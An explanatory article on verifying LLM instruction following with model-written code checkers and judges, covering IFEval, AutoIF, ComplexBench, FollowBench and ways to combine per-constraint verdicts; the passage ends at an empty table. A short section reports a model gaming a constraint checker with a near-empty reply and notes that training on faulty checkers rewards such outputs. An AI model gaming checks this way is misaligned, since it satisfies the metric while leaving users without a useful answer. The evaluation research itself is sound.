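# Verifying instructions with combined or conflicting constraints using generated code

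## Constraints, checkers and instructions with several requirements

"Instruction following" means how well a large language model's output does what a written instruction asks. This includes both the task and any conditions on the answer, such as its length, its form and the words it must avoid. To measure this ability or train models to improve it, researchers need verdicts on many thousands of outputs, far more than people can read. A common solution is to write a small program for each condition that checks the output and returns pass or fail. Since about 2024, language models have written many of these programs.

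Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to improve their coding skills, and wants the answer within 50 words, in a formal tone, as ten bullet points, with an example at the end. *Fine-Grained Constraint Generation-Verification for Improved Instruction-Following* (Liang, Hou and Wang, 2025) uses this instruction to illustrate a method for making training data. The question about coding is the request, and the other four parts are constraints. A constraint is a single requirement that the output either satisfies or violates.

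The word limit and the ten bullets are code-checkable constraints because a program can decide them from the text alone. The formal tone is a semantic constraint because deciding it requires judging meaning. The requirement to end with an example is harder to classify. A program could search the last sentence for the words "for instance", which would catch many examples but also pass a sentence that uses those words without giving one. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw roughly the same distinction between logic and semantic constraints in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, as do Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) between hard and soft constraints in *VERIF*.

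A checker is a program that returns pass or fail for one constraint. For the word limit, two lines of the programming language Python are enough:

```python
def evaluate(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 50
```

The `split` command cuts the response at each space or line break, `len` counts the pieces, and the comparison yields True or False. The program takes very little compute and returns the same result every time. It also imposes a definition of a word, which the user never gave. A hyphenated compound counts as one word, and so does a lone asterisk in front of a bullet point.

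Semantic constraints usually go to a language-model judge, which is prompted to say whether the output satisfies them. Su and colleagues point out that the verdict depends on the judge, since two models (or two people) can read the same passage differently. Still, results from Peng and colleagues support using code for code-checkable constraints and a judge for semantic ones. They tested how well several methods could pick which of two replies better followed an instruction. Model-written code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases where the worse reply broke a code-checkable constraint, but in only 13.2% where it broke a semantic one. A judge running on the reasoning model QwQ-32B picked correctly in 31.5% and 48.1% of these cases, respectively. Some of these figures are below chance, presumably because a tie counts as a miss, but the contrast is clear enough. The judge did worst on keyword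 and length constraints, which mostly require counting.

Both kinds of check can err in two ways. A false acceptance passes an output that violates the instruction, and a false rejection fails an output that follows it. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives, and also use those terms for single constraints. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the reply is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The reply has two grammatical sentences, but "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e". A one-line checker would catch this error, which a judge might miss.

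A judge's average agreement with human annotators can hide how often it misses violations. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.82 between its judge and human annotators. Lee and colleagues drew 653 constraints from two older benchmarks, one of them ComplexBench, a collection of instructions whose constraints combine in different ways. They found judges less dependable on the rarer constraints that an output violated or only partly met. The outputs fully satisfied 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that passed everything would be right 85% of the time and miss every violation.

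*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on errors in the related field of checking mathematical answers, finds that programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, while judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. In one of the studies it covers, a judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. There are exceptions, including one scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

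### Checkers written by hand

Checking instructions by program took its present form in 2023 with IFEval, a benchmark from Google. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed 25 types of what they called verifiable instructions. They excluded requests like "write with a funny tone", for which nobody can state an exact standard. A verifiable instruction might require an answer to contain a certain number of words, mention a keyword a certain number of times, avoid commas, or be entirely in a format such as JSON. Each type has its own short checking program, with blanks for the numbers and keywords.

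The benchmark has 541 prompts. To make them, Zhou and colleagues added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Even these simple constraints can be hard to check. One prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may write the line in bold, which in raw text puts asterisks around the words, and a program that looks for the exact string then wrongly rejects the output. IFEval therefore has a second, loose criterion, which tests eight versions of the output: the original, and every combination of removing the asterisks, dropping the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and dropping the last. If any version passes, the output passes. This fixes the cake example but can also let wrong answers through, because an answer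 that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

In late 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of the constraints under strict checking, and satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts. By late 2025, GPT-5 had reached 95.9% accuracy, according to Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They also found faults in the benchmark's checking programs. One tested "at least 6" as "less than 6", which shows that human-written checkers can be wrong even for simple constraints.

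Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a successor to IFEval, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It added 58 new constraint types, including a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. They found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50%, and concluded that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. However, someone has to write and test a program for each new type, and users invent constraints faster than people can write these programs.

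### Checkers written by a model

AutoIF, a method from the Qwen team at Alibaba, uses a language model to write both constraints and the code that checks them. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) start from a small set of handwritten constraints, such as answering only with words that begin with B, and have a model produce many variants. They then prompt the model to write, for each constraint, three test cases and a Python function named `evaluate`, which returns True if a response follows the constraint and False otherwise. Each test case pairs a sample response with the verdict that a correct function should return.

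The model answers the same prompt many times to produce a pool of functions and a pool of test cases for each constraint. The method then uses each pool to check the other, without anyone reading the functions. It keeps a function only if it runs without crashing and returns the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and it keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions return its expected verdict. It discards any constraint left with no functions or no test cases.

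In the next filter, the model reads a surviving function and describes in plain language the constraint it appears to test. A separate classifier compares this description with the original constraint and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. AutoIF discards the contradictions, about 15% of the total.

These filters help somewhat. When Dong, Lu and colleagues trained a small model on the resulting data, leaving out the cross-testing lowered its IFEval score by 3.0 points, leaving out the backward translation by 1.7, and leaving out all quality control by 3.8. But a majority vote removes only mistakes that most of the functions don't share, and some of the examples in the paper's appendix are wrong.

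One constraint there requires a response "under twenty words without sacrificing clarity". The checker wrongly accepts a response of exactly twenty words, an error that only a test case of that length would expose. For clarity, a semantic constraint, it checks only that the response is not empty. Another constraint requires a five-line verse with the rhyme scheme AABBA. Its checker compares the last character of each line, using the pattern AAABB instead of AABBA. Three lines of the verse being checked end with a comma and two with a full stop, so it passes because of its punctuation, although its last line ("course") does not rhyme with its first ("bright"). The verse had passed more than 80% of the functions written for the constraint.

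How common such errors are depends a good deal on what the checker has to test. Peng and colleagues had a model write checkers for lengths, formats and keywords only, reviewed them by hand and found "nearly no errors". By contrast, in *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for agent tasks, in which a model calls tools, changes records or repairs software. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Many tested for something that the task did not require. The models had tried out their drafts, but in the cases that Yin and colleagues examined, either the trial solutions rested on the same mistaken assumption as the draft or the model never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

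Agent tasks are much harder to check than word counts, so those percentages should not be applied to text constraints. But AutoIF's testing has the same weakness, because the same model writes both the checker and the cases that test it.

### What the verdicts are for

The most visible use is in benchmarks. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that Artificial Analysis, a widely read evaluation service, rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. They show that such a score can hide poor answers. Under a constraint requiring exactly five numbers, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which the checker correctly passed. A panel of judges rated how well the reply answered the request at 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the same model's reply without the constraint.

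Verdicts also filter training data. AutoIF keeps a reply as an example to imitate if it passes more than half of the functions. It also pairs these replies with ones that fail all the functions, so that a model can learn from the contrast. Liang and colleagues sample several replies to each instruction, score each one over all its constraints, and keep the best if its score clears a threshold.

Checkers' verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A reward is a number assigned to each output the model generates, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. For an instruction with several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted sum of the verdicts. An error in a checker matters more in training than in a benchmark, where it distorts a score once, because training repeats the error and the model learns to produce whatever the faulty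 checker accepts.

### From the parts to the whole

All of these uses involve breaking an instruction into constraints, checking each one separately and combining the verdicts. This assumes that correct checks of the parts add up to a correct check of the whole. AutoIF did not have to test this assumption because each of its seed instructions contains a single constraint. Dong, Lu and colleagues name combined instructions as a direction for later research. The request about coding skills shows how the assumption can fail.

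One way is interaction, where constraints affect each other's meaning. Suppose the answer has ten bullets and the tenth is the example. A checker that counts bullets passes it, and so does a judge looking for an example at the end, but the user gets nine points of advice instead of ten. If each bullet begins with an asterisk, the program above also counts the asterisks as words, so it finds 55 words in a 45-word answer and rejects it.

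Constraints can also contradict each other, so that no output can satisfy them all. A contradiction is easier to suspect than to establish. In Liang and colleagues' illustration, the supervising model drops the ten bullets as incompatible with the 50-word limit, but ten points of four words each would leave ten words for the example. The result would be cramped but possible. Dong, Zhang and colleagues found a real contradiction in IFEval, a prompt that both required and forbade commas. Even if both checkers are flawless, every output will fail one of them.

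The last is priority, where one constraint outranks another. Suppose the company running a chatbot requires all answers to be informal, and its rules take precedence over the user's wishes, but the user asks for a formal tone. Either a formal or an informal answer would pass one check and fail the other, and the two verdicts don't show whose rule comes first.

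## How constraints are joined in one instruction

The instruction about coding skills joins its constraints in the simplest way, by requiring one answer to satisfy all of them. Other instructions have more structure. A shop might tell its chatbot to sort each complaint by type and then write a reply, offering a refund only if the goods arrived broken. The constraints on the reply apply only after the chatbot has sorted the complaint, and the refund rule should have no effect on most complaints. A plain list of constraints leaves out both the order of the steps and the condition on the refund.

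Composition is the way an instruction joins its constraints. Much of the recent work on composition starts from ComplexBench, a benchmark that Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*.

### The composition types

ComplexBench sorts instructions into four basic types by how their constraints are joined. A *Single* instruction has one constraint, as in "Please summarize the following news." ComplexBench counts carrying out the request as a constraint. An *And* instruction has several constraints that apply at the same time, such as when the summary must also use bullet points and stay within 100 words. A list of checkers can represent an *And* instruction fairly well, because all the constraints always apply and their order doesn't matter. Most earlier benchmarks, including IFEval, cover only these two types.

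Chain joins several tasks that the model must complete in sequence, each with its own constraints. Wen and colleagues define it as a series of tasks in which the output of each may depend on the output of the one before. One example asks for an introduction to the Mona Lisa that gives the year of its creation, then the background, and finally the painting's impact. These three parts don't depend on each other, and only their order matters. Another instruction asks for song lyrics about tourism in Beijing and then for two comments praising the song, so the comments depend on the lyrics.

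Selection makes the constraints depend on a condition. For example, the model may have to introduce a painting in English if the work contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. A Selection has *m* branches, B₁ to Bₘ, and each branch is a task with its own expected output, Y₁ to Yₘ. A selection function S maps the condition to a branch number k, and the expected output of the whole instruction is then Yₖ. The Mona Lisa contains no animal, so S returns 2 and the answer should be in Chinese. An English description would be wrong even though it satisfies a constraint in the instruction.

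These types can also nest, because a task in a Chain or a branch of a Selection may contain further compositions. In one example, the model first classifies a customer's comment as positive or negative. If it is negative, the model identifies the reason, and its next task depends on whether that reason concerns the product itself.

*LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a training method, uses the same scheme under the names parallel, sequential, conditional and nested. It represents an instruction as a tree in which each leaf is a single constraint and each node above the leaves specifies how to join the branches below it. One of its instructions requires a short paragraph followed by a checklist. If the word "error" appears anywhere in the output, every checklist item must be in lowercase; otherwise, the paragraph must begin with a bolded core idea.

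This condition has to be checked differently from the one about paintings. Whether a painting contains an animal is a fact about the input, so someone can settle the correct branch in advance and store it with the instruction. Here the correct branch depends on whether the model's output contains the word "error", so a checker has to test the condition again for every output, which takes a one-line search in code. The scoring procedure that Ren and colleagues describe would not work here, because it has GPT-4.1 judge the condition from the input.

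Wen and colleagues examined 600 real instructions from a chat service with more than a million daily users. Half came from individuals for everyday use, and half from businesses and researchers. The everyday instructions had fairly simple compositions, which older benchmarks already covered. The professional ones were more complex and included Selection and nested structures. Every instruction fitted the taxonomy. The sample came from a single service, and the team had first narrowed the pool to instructions it considered representative and in high demand, so the result is better evidence for the broad contrast between the two groups than for any exact proportion.

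### Building ComplexBench

Twelve college students wrote the benchmark's instructions. They based each one on a reference instruction, taken from real use or an older benchmark, and reworked it until it contained a required number of constraints and compositions. Other annotators then checked that the new instruction was clear and difficult, and that every constraint made a real difference to the output. This produced 1,150 instructions in Chinese. A language model translated them into English, and people corrected the translation.

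The taxonomy has four types of constraint, divided into 19 narrower dimensions. Lexical constraints concern particular words. Format constraints cover features such as length, punctuation and templates, while semantic constraints cover topic, style, sentiment and character. Utility constraints include factual accuracy and whether the output does the task the user asked for.

For every constraint and composition in an instruction, the annotators also wrote a question with a yes-or-no answer. There are 5,306 of these, or about 4.6 per instruction. The instruction about the Beijing song has six:

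1. Does the output contain song lyrics?
2. Are the lyrics about Beijing tourism?
3. Are they in double quotation marks?
4. Do two comments follow the lyrics?
5. Do the comments strongly convey appreciation?
6. Is each comment around 20 words long?

The annotators marked questions 4 to 6 as dependent on question 1. The quotation marks belong only around the lyrics, and the length limit applies to each comment separately, so a program needs the right passage before it can check either. ComplexBench has a language model extract that passage and then applies a rule to it. In a sample of 200 instructions, however, rules could be used to answer only 17% of the questions, and a language-model judge had to answer the rest.

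In Selection instructions with two branches, the annotators had made the first branch the correct one about 70% of the time, so a model could reach that accuracy by ignoring the condition and always following the first branch. To remove this advantage, the annotators rewrote only the condition, leaving the branches and the selection function unchanged. For instance, they changed "Mona Lisa" to "Galloping horse", which makes English the correct language. They wrote *m* − 1 such variants for each instruction with *m* possible branches, so that the correct branch was equally likely to appear in each position. A model that always follows the first of two branches now chooses correctly only half the time.

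### The 2024 results

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, had the highest overall score. It scored 0.881 on And, 0.766 on Chain, 0.765 on Selection and 0.675 on instructions that contain both Chain and Selection. Each score is the share of yes-or-no questions passed, and a question counts as failed if another question it depends on has failed. All 15 models did best on And and worst on the combination of Chain and Selection. The weakest model, ChatGLM3-6B, scored 0.701 on And and 0.384 on the combination.

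Selection became even harder with more layers. GPT-4-1106 scored 0.815 on instructions with one layer, 0.772 with two and 0.694 with three or more. It passed 82% of the questions about whether its output followed the correct branch. Wen and colleagues suspect that choosing the branch is only part of the difficulty, and that the text of the other branches interferes while the model carries out the correct one.

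The gap between And and the other types cannot be attributed to composition alone. The adjustment for dependent questions lowers scores on Chain and Selection, where one early failure can cause several later questions to be counted as failed, but it cannot lower scores on And, which has no such dependencies. Instructions with a single And are also shorter, averaging 279 characters, against 753 for those with a single layer of Selection. GPT-4-1106 was both a tested model and the judge, so it graded its own outputs as well as those of the other models.

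The overall score of 0.800 is calculated over questions, but Wen and colleagues write that GPT-4 fails to complete 20% of complex instructions. The share of instructions with at least one failed question was presumably much higher than 20%.

Of the 19 dimensions, the models did worst on length. None of them passed more than 53.2% of the length questions.

### The coherent test

A model can get a Selection instruction right by luck, or because it happens to prefer the correct branch. Wen and colleagues used the rewritten conditions to test for this. They grouped all the versions of an instruction that differ only in their condition. In what they call the coherent test, a model gets credit for a group only if it passes every question for every version.

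With the instruction about paintings, a model that always writes in English can pass the version about the galloping horse but fails the one about the Mona Lisa. It therefore passes half of the versions and none of the groups. To pass the group, a model has to change its behavior when the condition changes.

On instructions with a single layer of Selection, stronger models' scores fell less than weaker models' when measured on whole groups instead of single versions. On multi-layer Selection, GPT-4 completed only 14.9% of the groups, and the smaller models completed none.

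The 14.9% is partly due to how strict the test is. A two-layer instruction like the one about customer comments has three final branches, so its group contains three versions with four or five questions each. If a model passed 77% of the questions and its errors were independent, it would get all 13 or so right only about 3% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, which helps explain why GPT-4 did better than that. The low figure alone is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-4 misread the conditions. The drop from single versions to groups, and how much smaller it is for stronger models, is better evidence.

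### Newer models

Scores have risen since. The most detailed newer results are in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (UTU Team, 2025), which includes scores by composition type for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Composition | Instructions | GPT-4-1106 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 475 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
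| Chain | 240 | 0.766 | 0.832 |
| Selection | 350 | 0.765 | 0.823 |
| Selection and Chain | 85 | 0.675 | 0.801 |
| All | 1,150 | 0.800 | 0.862 |

The order is the same as in 2024, but the gap between And and the hardest category has shrunk from about 21 points to 12. The UTU Team used a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

Comparing scores across papers is generally risky. The UTU Team gives the reasoning model QwQ-32B an overall score of 84.5 out of 100, while Ren and colleagues give it 73.3. This 11-point gap is larger than most of the improvements reported in this area. A change of judge may not be enough to explain it. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescored a model from an original paper with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the model's ComplexBench score fell only from 65.8 to 65.0. Other settings, such as the language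 version or the limit on output length, could also differ.

With that caution, the best open models in 2026 score in the mid-80s. Yang and colleagues report 83.5 for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 85.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model that they trained on instructions with hidden reasoning steps. They describe their model as level with or slightly behind the strongest closed models across the benchmarks they used, in a comparison that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

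Splitting instructions into parts lowered a model's score in an older study but raised another model's score in a newer one. Wen and colleagues had people divide the instructions into steps, which GPT-3.5 then carried out over several turns. Its overall score fell from 0.682 to 0.652, probably because early mistakes carried over into later steps. But when the UTU Team gave Qwen2.5-7B a correct breakdown made by people, its score rose from 74.5 to 76.3, and its score on Selection rose from 65.7 to 70.5. The team attributes the gain to removing parts that did not apply. Both results make sense if models benefit from knowing which constraints are active but lose track over many turns. Breakdowns made by people are rarely available in practice.

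ComplexBench marks its structure explicitly, with words such as "if" and "then". In *CCR-Bench*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks increase difficulty by adding separate constraints, while the constraints in real work are less neatly separated. Their benchmark has 174 tasks, 70 of which test workflows such as booking a flight. Some workflows contain a smaller procedure that isn't explicitly marked in the instructions. The model has to infer when to start it, then return to the point where it left the main workflow. For the tasks drawn from realistic situations, experts wrote scripts that check whether the final state matches the intended one. Of the eight models tested, only Gemini-2.5-Pro passed the paper's threshold for workflows.

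### Adding one constraint at a time

An instruction can also become harder because it contains more constraints. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures this. It starts with a plain request, such as "Recommend 5 films to me." At level 1 the films must be Chinese, and at level 2 they must also date from before 1990. Each level adds one constraint, up to five. The benchmark has 820 instructions, or 164 series of five.

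Most series add constraints of a single kind (content, situation, style or format). A smaller group mixes kinds, since real requests often do. For many series, a language model proposed the additions, and people then selected or corrected them. Two annotators checked every instruction, and a third settled disagreements.

The Example category differs from the others because higher levels add distraction rather than requirements that a checker could test separately. The prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, and each new level adds a misleading one. Level 5 therefore has four misleading examples, but the model still has only one pattern to follow.

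The request stays the same at every level, so if a model succeeds at level 3 and fails at level 4, the two instructions differ by only one constraint. ComplexBench doesn't allow this comparison, because its And, Chain and Selection instructions differ in topic and length as well as in structure. Jiang and colleagues use the levels to estimate how many constraints a model can handle before it fails. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 handled about three in a row on average, and all 13 models tested got worse as the level rose.

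Each series adds its constraints in a fixed order. A failure at level 4 could mean that four constraints are too many, or that the fourth was difficult on its own. Giving the same constraints in several orders would help tell these explanations apart.

More recent results suggest that the number of constraints matters mainly because each one is another chance to fail. Yang and colleagues built a test set with five levels, set by the number of constraints. Many of the constraints require an inference; an instruction could, for example, limit an answer to as many paragraphs as a cube has faces. GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested on it, satisfied individual requirements almost as often at the highest level (83.9%) as at the lowest (86.3%), but the share of instructions in which it satisfied every requirement fell from 77.7% to 46.4%. (The two measures differ even at the lowest level because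 many conversations include extra criteria for a judge.) The requests also change from level to level, unlike in FollowBench, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of adding any one constraint.

*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark from November, controls difficulty in more than one way. Its tasks spread constraints over the turns of a conversation, and its analysis covers both the number of constraints and the conversation's length. During construction, a strong model attempts every task, and a task is kept only if the model satisfies all its constraints. This rules out combinations that no output could satisfy, which repeatedly adding constraints might otherwise produce.

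FollowBench joins constraints only with And. None of its series tests whether a model can carry out tasks in the right order or ignore a constraint whose condition is false. ComplexBench is the better test of these abilities. Its coherent test is the closest to FollowBench's method, since it also changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

Constraints joined by And can still depend on each other. One FollowBench series asks why the moon is visible during the day. Level 1 requires a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation", and level 2 limits each explanation to 20 words. If the model writes paragraphs instead of a table, it isn't clear what the word limit applies to, or whether a checker should count it as met.

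Neither benchmark keeps the constraints the same and changes only how the instruction joins them. A direct test might use two instructions for the same summary. The first would require it to be formal and under 100 words, and the second would require it to be formal only if it exceeds 100 words. The same two checkers would run on both outputs, but a short, informal summary would violate the first instruction and follow the second.

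## Turning separate verdicts into one score

If a model answers the request about coding skills in 45 words, with a formal tone and an example at the end, but writes nine bullet points instead of ten, it meets three of the four constraints. Benchmarks use several scoring rules, so this answer could earn three quarters of the credit or none.

### Strict and average scores

Let an instruction have n constraints, and let sⱼ be the verdict on constraint j, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The strict score multiplies the verdicts:

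strict = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so the strict score is 1 only if every constraint passes. The average score is the share of constraints that pass:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The answer with nine bullets has a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.75.

For a whole benchmark, the mean of the strict scores is the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint. The average score can be computed in two ways when some instructions have more constraints than others. Suppose one output passes both constraints of a short instruction, and another passes two of the eight in a long one. Averaging within each instruction first gives (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625. Pooling all the constraints gives 4/10, or 0.4, because the long instruction counts four times as much as the short one. *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal scientific tasks, reports the strict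 score and both versions of the average.

FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, and two of its three metrics are satisfaction rates calculated at each level. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions whose constraints are all satisfied. The soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints satisfied in each instruction, averaged over instructions. All instructions at a level have the same number of constraints, so pooling the constraints from every instruction gives the same soft rate.

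At level 1, which has only one constraint, GPT-4 scored 84.7% on both metrics. At level 5, it satisfied 72.3% of the constraints (the soft rate) and met all five in 61.9% of cases (the hard rate). The gap was wider for ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest model that Jiang and colleagues tested, which had a soft rate of 45.0% and a hard rate of 21.4% at level 5.

The third metric, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is the average number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from level 1. Let Sᵢₙ be the strict score on series i at level n, and let g be the number of series. Then:

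CSL = (1/g) × Σᵢ maxₗ (l × Sᵢ₁ × Sᵢ₂ × … × Sᵢₗ)

The product stays at 1 until the first failure and is 0 from then on, so the maximum is the last level before that failure. (The original formula has "arg max" instead of "max", which gives the same number unless the model fails at level 1, where the intended value is presumably 0.) GPT-4 had a CSL of 3.3, and ChatGLM3-6B had a CSL of 1.6.

CSL ignores any success after the first failure. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 but fails level 3 has a CSL of 2. Such recoveries are common. After failing a level, GPT-4 failed all the later ones only 42.2% of the time. CSL is therefore a rather pessimistic estimate of how many constraints a model can handle.

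### Dependency aggregation

The strict and average scores depend only on the list of verdicts, not on how the instruction joins its constraints. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to offer a refund if the goods arrived broken. If the parcel is late, the chatbot should apologize, give a new delivery date and use fewer than 80 words. Every reply must end with the shop's name. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the chatbot replies with a short apology for broken goods, a refund and the shop's name.

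| Question | Verdict | After dependency aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the reply follow the branch for late parcels? | no | no |
| 2. Does it apologize? | yes | no |
| 3. Does it have fewer than 80 words? | yes | no |
| 4. Does it give a new delivery date? | no | no |
| 5. Does it end with the shop's name? | yes | yes |

The average score is 3/5, which seems high for a reply to the wrong complaint. The strict score is 0. Dependency aggregation gives 1/5, because questions 2 to 4 belong to the branch for late parcels and count as failed when question 1 fails. The requirement about the shop's name applies to every reply, so question 5 still counts as passed.

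ComplexBench uses this rule. Let r(q) be the verdict on question q, and let Dep(q) be the set of questions that q depends on. The adjusted verdict is:

r′(q) = r(q) AND r(p) for every p in Dep(q)

The final score is the decomposed requirements following ratio, or DRFR, a pooled average that Wen and colleagues took from an older benchmark, InFoBench. They apply it to the adjusted verdicts:

DRFR = (number of questions with r′(q) = 1) / (number of questions)

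Both counts cover the whole benchmark, so an instruction with more questions has more weight. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also uses ComplexBench and its dependency rule but reports the proportion of constraints satisfied per instruction, so its scores are not directly comparable.

The rule's severity depends on which dependencies the annotators mark. Wen and colleagues write that in a Chain, all questions about a task depend on those about the task before it. In their example about the Beijing song, however, the questions about the two comments depend only on whether the output contains lyrics. An output whose only error is missing quotation marks around the lyrics therefore scores 5/6. Under the rule as written, it would also fail the three questions about the comments and score 2/6. The annotators' choice seems more sensible here, since missing quotation marks do not make the comments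 worse.

Another problem is that a task in a longer Chain can keep its credit even when a task it indirectly depends on fails, because the formula uses the original verdicts r(p), not the adjusted ones. Suppose the first of three tasks fails and the other two pass. If the annotators list only the second task as a prerequisite of the third, the second loses its credit but the third keeps it. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, avoids this with a recursive score, in which a conclusion earns credit only if all its direct and indirect prerequisites hold. A failed conclusion doesn't affect conclusions on independent branches.

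Dependency aggregation also makes some verdicts much more important than others. Suppose the chatbot answers the complaint about the late parcel perfectly, but the judge mistakenly answers "no" to question 1. The average score falls from 1 to 4/5, while dependency aggregation gives 1/5, because the wrong verdict cancels three correct ones. A mistaken "yes" can also distort the score. For the reply in the table, a "yes" to question 1 would have raised the score from 1/5 to 4/5.

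A program usually can't tell which branch an output follows, so ComplexBench leaves these questions to the language-model judge. A developer who wants to know how well a model controls length would do better to look at the original verdicts, because the adjusted verdict doesn't show that the reply in the table stayed under 80 words.

### Extracting the passage to check

ComplexBench has a language model extract the relevant passage before it applies a rule, as with the Beijing song. Another of its instructions asks for an example of continuous learning within 200 words, then an article of around 500 words arguing against the example. A program that counted the words in the whole response would reject it even if the example was short enough.

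The extracting model therefore receives the instruction, the response and the scoring question, and copies out only the example. The rule that checks its length is roughly:

```python
len(passage) < 200
```

The prompt requires the extracting model to copy the passage exactly, whether or not it satisfies the constraint, because the model might otherwise select only the text that passes. If a question concerns several passages, such as the dialogue in every shot of a film script, the model separates them with a marker. It writes "All" if the question is about the whole response and "None" if the passage doesn't exist. The program has to treat "None" as a special case, since the word would easily pass a length limit.

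Even this one-line rule wrongly rejects a passage of exactly 200, which the instruction allows. Whether the rule works also depends on the passage's language, because Python's `len` counts the characters in a string, which suits a Chinese length limit but not an English one. *When Thinking Fails* translated all the scoring rules into English and checked them by hand.

### Agreement with human judgment

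Wen and colleagues tested their method on 200 instructions, with responses from five models and GPT-4 as the judge. Human annotators decided whether each response satisfied each of its scoring questions. The comparison included direct scoring, a simpler method in which the judge gives the whole response a mark from 1 to 10, and a mark above 5 counts as a "yes" to every question.

| Questions | Judge with extraction and rules | Judge alone | Direct scoring |
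|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-defined (17%) | 95.36% | 82.02% | 62.02% |
| Open-ended (83%) | 86.28% | 86.28% | 77.83% |
| All | 87.82% | 85.56% | 75.18% |

On questions that a rule can decide, using rules raised agreement with the annotators by 13 points, to 95.36%. That figure includes any extraction mistakes, so the extraction step seems to have worked well. Few questions are rule-defined, however, so overall agreement rose by only 2.3 points. On the open-ended questions, which include those about branches, the judge still disagreed with the annotators about one time in seven.

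A second test checked the combined score against human preferences. For each of 500 pairs of responses, annotators chose the better one or declared a tie. ComplexBench's score agreed with the annotators on 61.4% of the pairs, compared with 57.4% without dependency aggregation and 51.2% for direct scoring. The gain from dependencies was 20 pairs out of 500. This is decent evidence that structure matters to people, but the agreement is modest. Wen and colleagues did not test a strict score, under which two responses tie whenever each breaks at least one constraint.

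Jiang and colleagues tested strict verdicts in FollowBench, though on only 100 cases. Three experts decided whether each response satisfied all its constraints, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The judge agreed with that vote in 88% of cases, slightly more than the 85% agreement among the experts. The judge's prompt showed how the instruction had grown from one level to the next. Agreement fell to 79% without that history, and was 67% with a single mark for the whole response.

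In both benchmarks, asking about individual constraints matched human judgment better than asking for an overall mark. The tests don't show whether people would prefer a strict or an average score.

### When the strict and average scores diverge

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) contains the largest comparison of the two scores. Each prompt in its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses between one and 12 of 36 constraint types. One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e". The essay must have three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contain no word longer than eight characters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

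Vasileva used code to check every constraint and avoided language-model judges because they too may have trouble with many constraints at once. The benchmark joins all constraints with And, and a program discards combinations it recognizes as impossible. Fifteen models answered the prompts, which produced 314,108 verdicts on satisfiable combinations.

With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of individual constraints, but only 5.7% of outputs satisfied all eight. If each constraint had independently had a 40.7% chance of being satisfied, under 0.1% of outputs would have satisfied all eight. The actual rate is higher partly because the 40.7% pools very different models (at eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.1%) and partly because failures tend to occur in the same outputs.

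The strict score is the right one when another program will read the output and any violation makes it unusable. In that case, about one output in 18 would be usable. The average score is more useful for finding out what a model does badly, and it still distinguishes between models when hardly any output passes every constraint. With 12 constraints, the strict score was 1.4% and the average score was 29.2%.

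An average score can't show how failures are distributed. Imagine a model that satisfies every constraint in half of its outputs and none in the other half, and another that satisfies half of the constraints in every output. Both have an average score of 50%, but their strict scores are 50% and 0%. Vasileva's rankings show that this matters in practice:

| Model | Average score | Rank | Strict score | Rank |
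|---|---|---|---|---|
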